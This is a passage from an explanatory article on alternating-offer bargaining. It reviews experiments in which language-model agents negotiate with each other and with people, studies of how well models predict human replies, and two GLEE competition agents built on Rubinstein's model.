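Deng and colleagues then used the formula to infer the discount factor from the seller's share. If both agents have the same discount factor δ, the seller, who moves first, gets 1/(1 + δ) of the surplus. When the instructions told both agents to be patient, the seller got about 0.63, which implies a δ of 0.59. When each instruction began "You are a busy agent, and you want to close the deal quickly", the seller got about 0.78, which implies a δ of 0.28.

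The price can't show that patience changed, because a buyer's acceptance threshold also depends on what he expects to get in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.28, a buyer who expects 0.78 next round will accept 0.22 now. A buyer with a discount factor of 0.9 will also accept 0.22 if he expects only 0.24 next round because he doubts that the seller would accept much less than 0.76. Fear that the talks will break down also lowers the threshold. The instruction to hurry also told the agents to settle for a slightly worse price if necessary, so it may have changed their replies directly.

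In another treatment, Deng and colleagues kept the instruction to hurry but no longer told the seller what the item was worth to the buyer. The seller's share fell from 0.78 to about 0.5. Someone who applied the formula to this price would conclude that the agents had become perfectly patient, when only the seller's information had changed. The formula assumes full information, but an analyst who has only the prices may not know what each side knew.

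### Nine models with known discount factors

One remedy is to give the agents their discount factors. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) did this in 9,840 negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment. The buyer knew whether demand would be high or low, while the seller thought each equally likely. Each knew both discount factors.

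In the main experiment, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, 98.9 percent of negotiations ended in a deal. The deals realised 95.4 percent of the possible surplus before discounting. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, whereas rational players with the same information would need 1.25. After discounting, 66 percent of the surplus was left, compared with 96 percent in theory.

The more patient model got the larger share, as the theory predicts, but the shares were less unequal than predicted. With discount factors of 0.9 for the buyer and 0.4 for the seller, the buyer should get about 91 percent of the surplus but got 71 percent. With 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, the buyer should get about 13 percent but got 40 percent. The models still followed the theory better than people did in the laboratory games with discounting, where the more patient player tended to get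 less.

Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90 percent of the variation in buyers' shares that their factors explain. Those factors explain only about 15 percent of the total variation, so patience accounts for about 14 percent of the total. The factors did not include which company made the model, and this also affected buyers' shares considerably. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got 70 percent on average with Alibaba's models, 50 percent with Google's and 40 percent with OpenAI's.

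In one treatment, Liang and Xu removed discounting from both the instructions and the payoffs. If players lose nothing by waiting, Rubinstein's model without a last round allows any split. The models still settled, after an average of 4.02 rounds, compared with 3.39 when both discount factors were 0.9. They realised about as much of the surplus as before, and buyers again did best with Alibaba's models and worst with OpenAI's. Something other than the stated discounting therefore leads the models to settle. They may predict few further concessions from the other side, act to avoid losing the deal, or compromise by habit, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Liang and Xu also don't try to separate impatience from the risk of breakdown.

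When the strongest language models from different companies bargained with each other, Gemini 3 Pro got 67 percent of the surplus as a buyer, while Qwen3-Max kept only 27 percent as a seller. Gemini's first offers typically claimed 82 to 92 percent for itself. This looks like the advantage that Dias and Vetschera's model gives to the more confident side, but Liang and Xu didn't measure either language model's estimate of what the other would accept.

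High opening demands also did well in a tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran among five models. It included 15,000 negotiations in which neither side knew the other's limit. The most successful model opened far from its own limit and then made measured concessions. It got the largest share of the surplus and the most deals. A high opening demand does little harm if the other side keeps negotiating, so a bargainer can open high without expecting the other side to accept.

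More patience did not always help in Liang and Xu's experiment, although it never hurts in Rubinstein's model. They calculated what a firm with a true discount factor of 0.9 would earn if it gave its agent a different one. Five of the nine models earned more on average as buyers when the instructions understated the firm's patience. A buyer told to be patient may hold out longer than the better terms are worth, and the seller, who also sees the figure, may respond badly.

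OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. Liang and Xu expect the exact shares and rankings to change with each version, so their figures don't measure what the newest models can do.

### People bargaining with GPT-5.4

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) used a three-round game from Ochs and Roth's laboratory study. At the University of Osaka, 78 people each played ten games, each over 100 points. The discount factor was 0.6 for player 1 and 0.4 for player 2. By backward induction, player 2 could keep 40 points in round 2, which are worth 16 in round 1, so the equilibrium opening offer is 16.

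A third of the participants played each other, and the rest knowingly played GPT-5.4. On average, people offered 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to the model. Almost nobody offered 16 or less.

Offering the model more than twice the equilibrium amount was close to the most profitable choice for player 1. Fu and colleagues separately asked GPT-5.4 to respond 100 times to every possible opening offer. When it refused, it usually offered 60 points to player 1 in round 2, which are worth 36 to her in round 1. The last column shows what each offer would earn her on average, calculated from these replies.

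| Offer to GPT-5.4 | Acceptance rate | Player 1's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30% | 48.0 |
| 30 | 62% | 57.1 |
| 34 | 84% | 61.2 |
| 38 | 98% | 61.5 |
| 40 | Almost 100% | About 60 |

The model very rarely accepted the lowest offers, so a player who offered 16 would probably have earned little more than 36. Knowing the equilibrium would have been much less useful than knowing how this opponent responds. Participants lowered their offers by about a point per game, which suggests they were learning how low they could go.

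Overconfidence about acceptance can't explain the language model's refusals, because it would usually have done worse even if its counteroffer had been accepted. When it refused 24 points and asked for 40, for example, the 40 points would have been worth only 16 after discounting. In the main experiment, 40 of its 41 refusals were disadvantageous in this way, as were most refusals in the earlier experiments with people.

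As player 1, GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 games. People usually accepted, but the offers varied too little to tell whether a lower one would have earned the model more. The model had no memory of earlier games, so it couldn't have learned from the replies in them.

In another treatment, participants were told that their own payment might depend on what the model earned in someone else's game. Points they gave the model could therefore benefit another person. They accepted 98 percent of offers below 50 points, compared with 86 percent when the model's points benefited nobody. Nearly all the offers were 40 points in both cases, so an estimate of the acceptance rate based only on the size of the offer would have been wrong in at least one case.

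Fu and colleagues also asked participants beforehand what they expected others to offer. Participants whose overestimates of human offers were ten points larger later offered about two points more themselves, and as responders they were less willing to accept unequal offers. The study measured expectations about offers but didn't ask participants how likely they thought acceptance was.

### Stated confidence and confidence inferred from behaviour

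A language model's stated expectations may not match how it bargains. When Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain its opening offers, it noted in one explanation that player 2 should accept 17 points or more, but it offered 40 "to make acceptance attractive". As a responder, it refused 24 points most of the time. Going by the explanation, we would think the model expected 17 points to be enough, but its offer suggests that it treated anything much below 40 as carrying some risk.

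Asking a language model to explain its offer may also change the offer. GPT-5.4 made the equilibrium offer of 16 once in 260 games with participants. When the instructions also asked for an explanation, it made that offer in 26 of 260 trials.

Confident language is also a poor guide to how well a model bargains. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, one side lost money in 36 percent of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations, mostly because the buyer agreed to pay more than the goods would bring in. The models made such mistakes while writing confidently about their strategy. The three strongest models made none when bargaining with copies of themselves.

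*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tests how well language models predict people's replies. The data came from GLEE, a set of economic games that includes alternating-offer bargaining with discounting. People had played these games without knowing that their opponents were language models. The researchers showed each model a game up to the point where the person had to reply, then compared the probabilities it assigned to "accept" and "reject" as the next word.

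Shapira and colleagues tested 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version, trained further to give answers that people approve of. On 1,788 bargaining decisions, the base model predicted people's choices better in 75 of the 79 pairs that could be compared. In round one, the aligned models did better. They suggest that aligned models predict how people ought to behave, which works until the players start reacting to each other's earlier moves. If so, an aligned model may misjudge people most in the later rounds, after someone has refused an offer.

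They measured the correlation between predicted probabilities and actual replies, which doesn't show whether the probabilities are right. A model that gave a 20 percent chance to every offer people accepted and 10 percent to every offer they refused would have a perfect correlation, but a bargainer who relied on those figures would be far too pessimistic. A good prediction also helps only if the model uses it when choosing an offer.

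### Two agents in the GLEE competition

In the 2026 GLEE Competition, developers entered agents that bargained with people and with each other. One entry tried to estimate the values that go into Rubinstein's formula, and another adjusted the formula's result to fit how others played. Neither entry could make the binding commitments that DiGiovanni expects future AI bargainers to make.

*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes an agent that asks for roughly the Rubinstein share when there is no fixed last round and uses backward induction when there is. If the opponent's discount factor is hidden, the agent considers ten possible values from 0.5 to 0.99. After each offer, it gives more weight to the values that would have led a Rubinstein player to make a similar demand. The agent also has practical limits, such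 as asking for between 30 and 70 percent in games with no fixed end, and opening with an even split when it is impatient and doesn't know the opponent's discount factor.

This method has the same weakness as inferring patience from prices. An impatient opponent who overestimates what the agent will accept may make the same demand as a patient one. In an early version, a single demand raised the agent's estimate of the opponent's discount factor from 0.819 to 0.92. If the agent's own factor is 0.9, this change lowers the agent's Rubinstein share from 0.69 to 0.47, so the opponent could profit from its overestimate. Arnold then made the agent update its estimate more slowly.

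The estimates made very little difference to the agent's score against 11 kinds of simulated opponent. On a scale where an even split scores 0, the agent averaged 0.238 with the estimates and 0.234 when Arnold replaced them with a fixed guess. It scored 0.467 against an opponent that bargained roughly as the theory assumes, but only 0.011 against one that never conceded.

The other agent, from Srivastava and Aqlan's *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026), starts from the same theoretical shares but adjusts them using records of earlier games. Early in a game, it aims for a payoff that only a tenth of earlier players in the same position exceeded, and it lowers this target in later rounds. If the theoretical share is 0.53 and the target is 0.6, the agent asks for 0.6. Its demand is normally capped at a figure between 0.52 and 0.8, whatever the theory implies. In some kinds of game where opening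 with an even split worked well, it does that instead.

When responding, the agent compares the offer with 90 percent of the discounted value of continuing, to allow for the risk that holding out will fail. It always accepts an offer that matches what the most successful tenth of earlier players earned, within set limits. The records contain payoffs, not acceptance rates, so the agent can infer only indirectly what opponents will accept.

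| | Arnold's agent | Srivastava and Aqlan's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its demands | Rubinstein share with estimated patience | Theoretical share adjusted to earlier players' payoffs |
| Bargaining rating | 1996 at its peak | 2031 at the end |
| Overall place | 55th of 198 teams | 26th of 71 ranked accounts |

The difference in ratings is too small to show which approach is better. Srivastava and Aqlan also ran three copies of their agent. Their bargaining ratings ranged from 1987 to 2231, although all three ended up using the same rules. The overall rankings also cover two other kinds of game and are based on different ways of counting entrants.

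Srivastava and Aqlan provide better evidence by removing parts of their own agent. They replayed 4,000 recorded bargaining games from each of three periods, using a statistical model to fill in replies that the records didn't determine. The competition ranks each payoff against those of earlier players in the same position. The table shows how many percentile points the agent lost with each change.

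| Version of the agent | Loss in all replays | Loss where the records settled every reply |
|---|---|---|
| Without the adjustment to other players | 3.4 to 4.1 | 3.1 to 5.4 |
| Theoretical shares only | About 25 | 5.2 to 8.5 |
| Even splits only | 13.4 to 14.2 | 5.5 to 7.5 |

The last column is more reliable because it doesn't depend on guesses about how opponents would have replied. It suggests that adjusting to other players improves results by a few percentile points, and that relying on theory alone lowers results about as much as always insisting on an even split.

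The agent needs only rough knowledge of its opponents to get most of this benefit. It lost only 1.1 points when Srivastava and Aqlan removed the records of earlier payoffs but kept the fixed limits on demands, compared with 4.3 when they removed both. It lost less than 0.2 points when they changed its allowance for the risk of holding out from 90 percent to 80 or 100.

In some cases, though, a precise belief about acceptance would be valuable. In one group of games with hidden discount factors and no known last round, opponents accepted 83 percent of opening offers of exactly half, but only 61 percent of offers of 0.48. Under the accept-or-counter rule, an agent should offer the extra 0.02 unless it expects to get more than about 0.445 after a refusal. An agent that assumed acceptance rises smoothly with offer size would miss this jump.

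More acceptances didn't always lead to a better result. For 45 hours, one copy of the agent opened every game with an even split and accepted modest offers early. It settled 66 percent of its games in round one, compared with about 50 percent for the unchanged copies, but ranked 2.4 percentile points lower on average. The replay method's estimate of the loss from the same change was about twice as large, so its estimates of the other effects may also be too large.

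The opponents in these records also behaved quite differently from Rubinstein's players. Srivastava and Aqlan estimated the acceptance thresholds of programs facing an agent with a discount factor of 0.95. In one common setting, the typical threshold was 0.28 for programs with a discount factor of 0.8 and just over 0.5 for those that lost nothing by waiting. Rubinstein's formula for a game with no last round gives 0.17 and 1, respectively. More patient opponents held out for more, as the theory predicts, but an agent that used the formula would have offered the impatient ones too little and the patient ones far too much.

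Because the competition scores players by rank instead of by the money they earn, these results don't show how much a better acceptance belief is worth in a real sale. If many players earn exactly half the surplus, a player who raises their payoff from 0.49 to 0.51 overtakes all of them, while raising it from 0.51 to 0.6 may overtake only a few more. To a seller who keeps the money, the second improvement is worth more than four times as much as the first.
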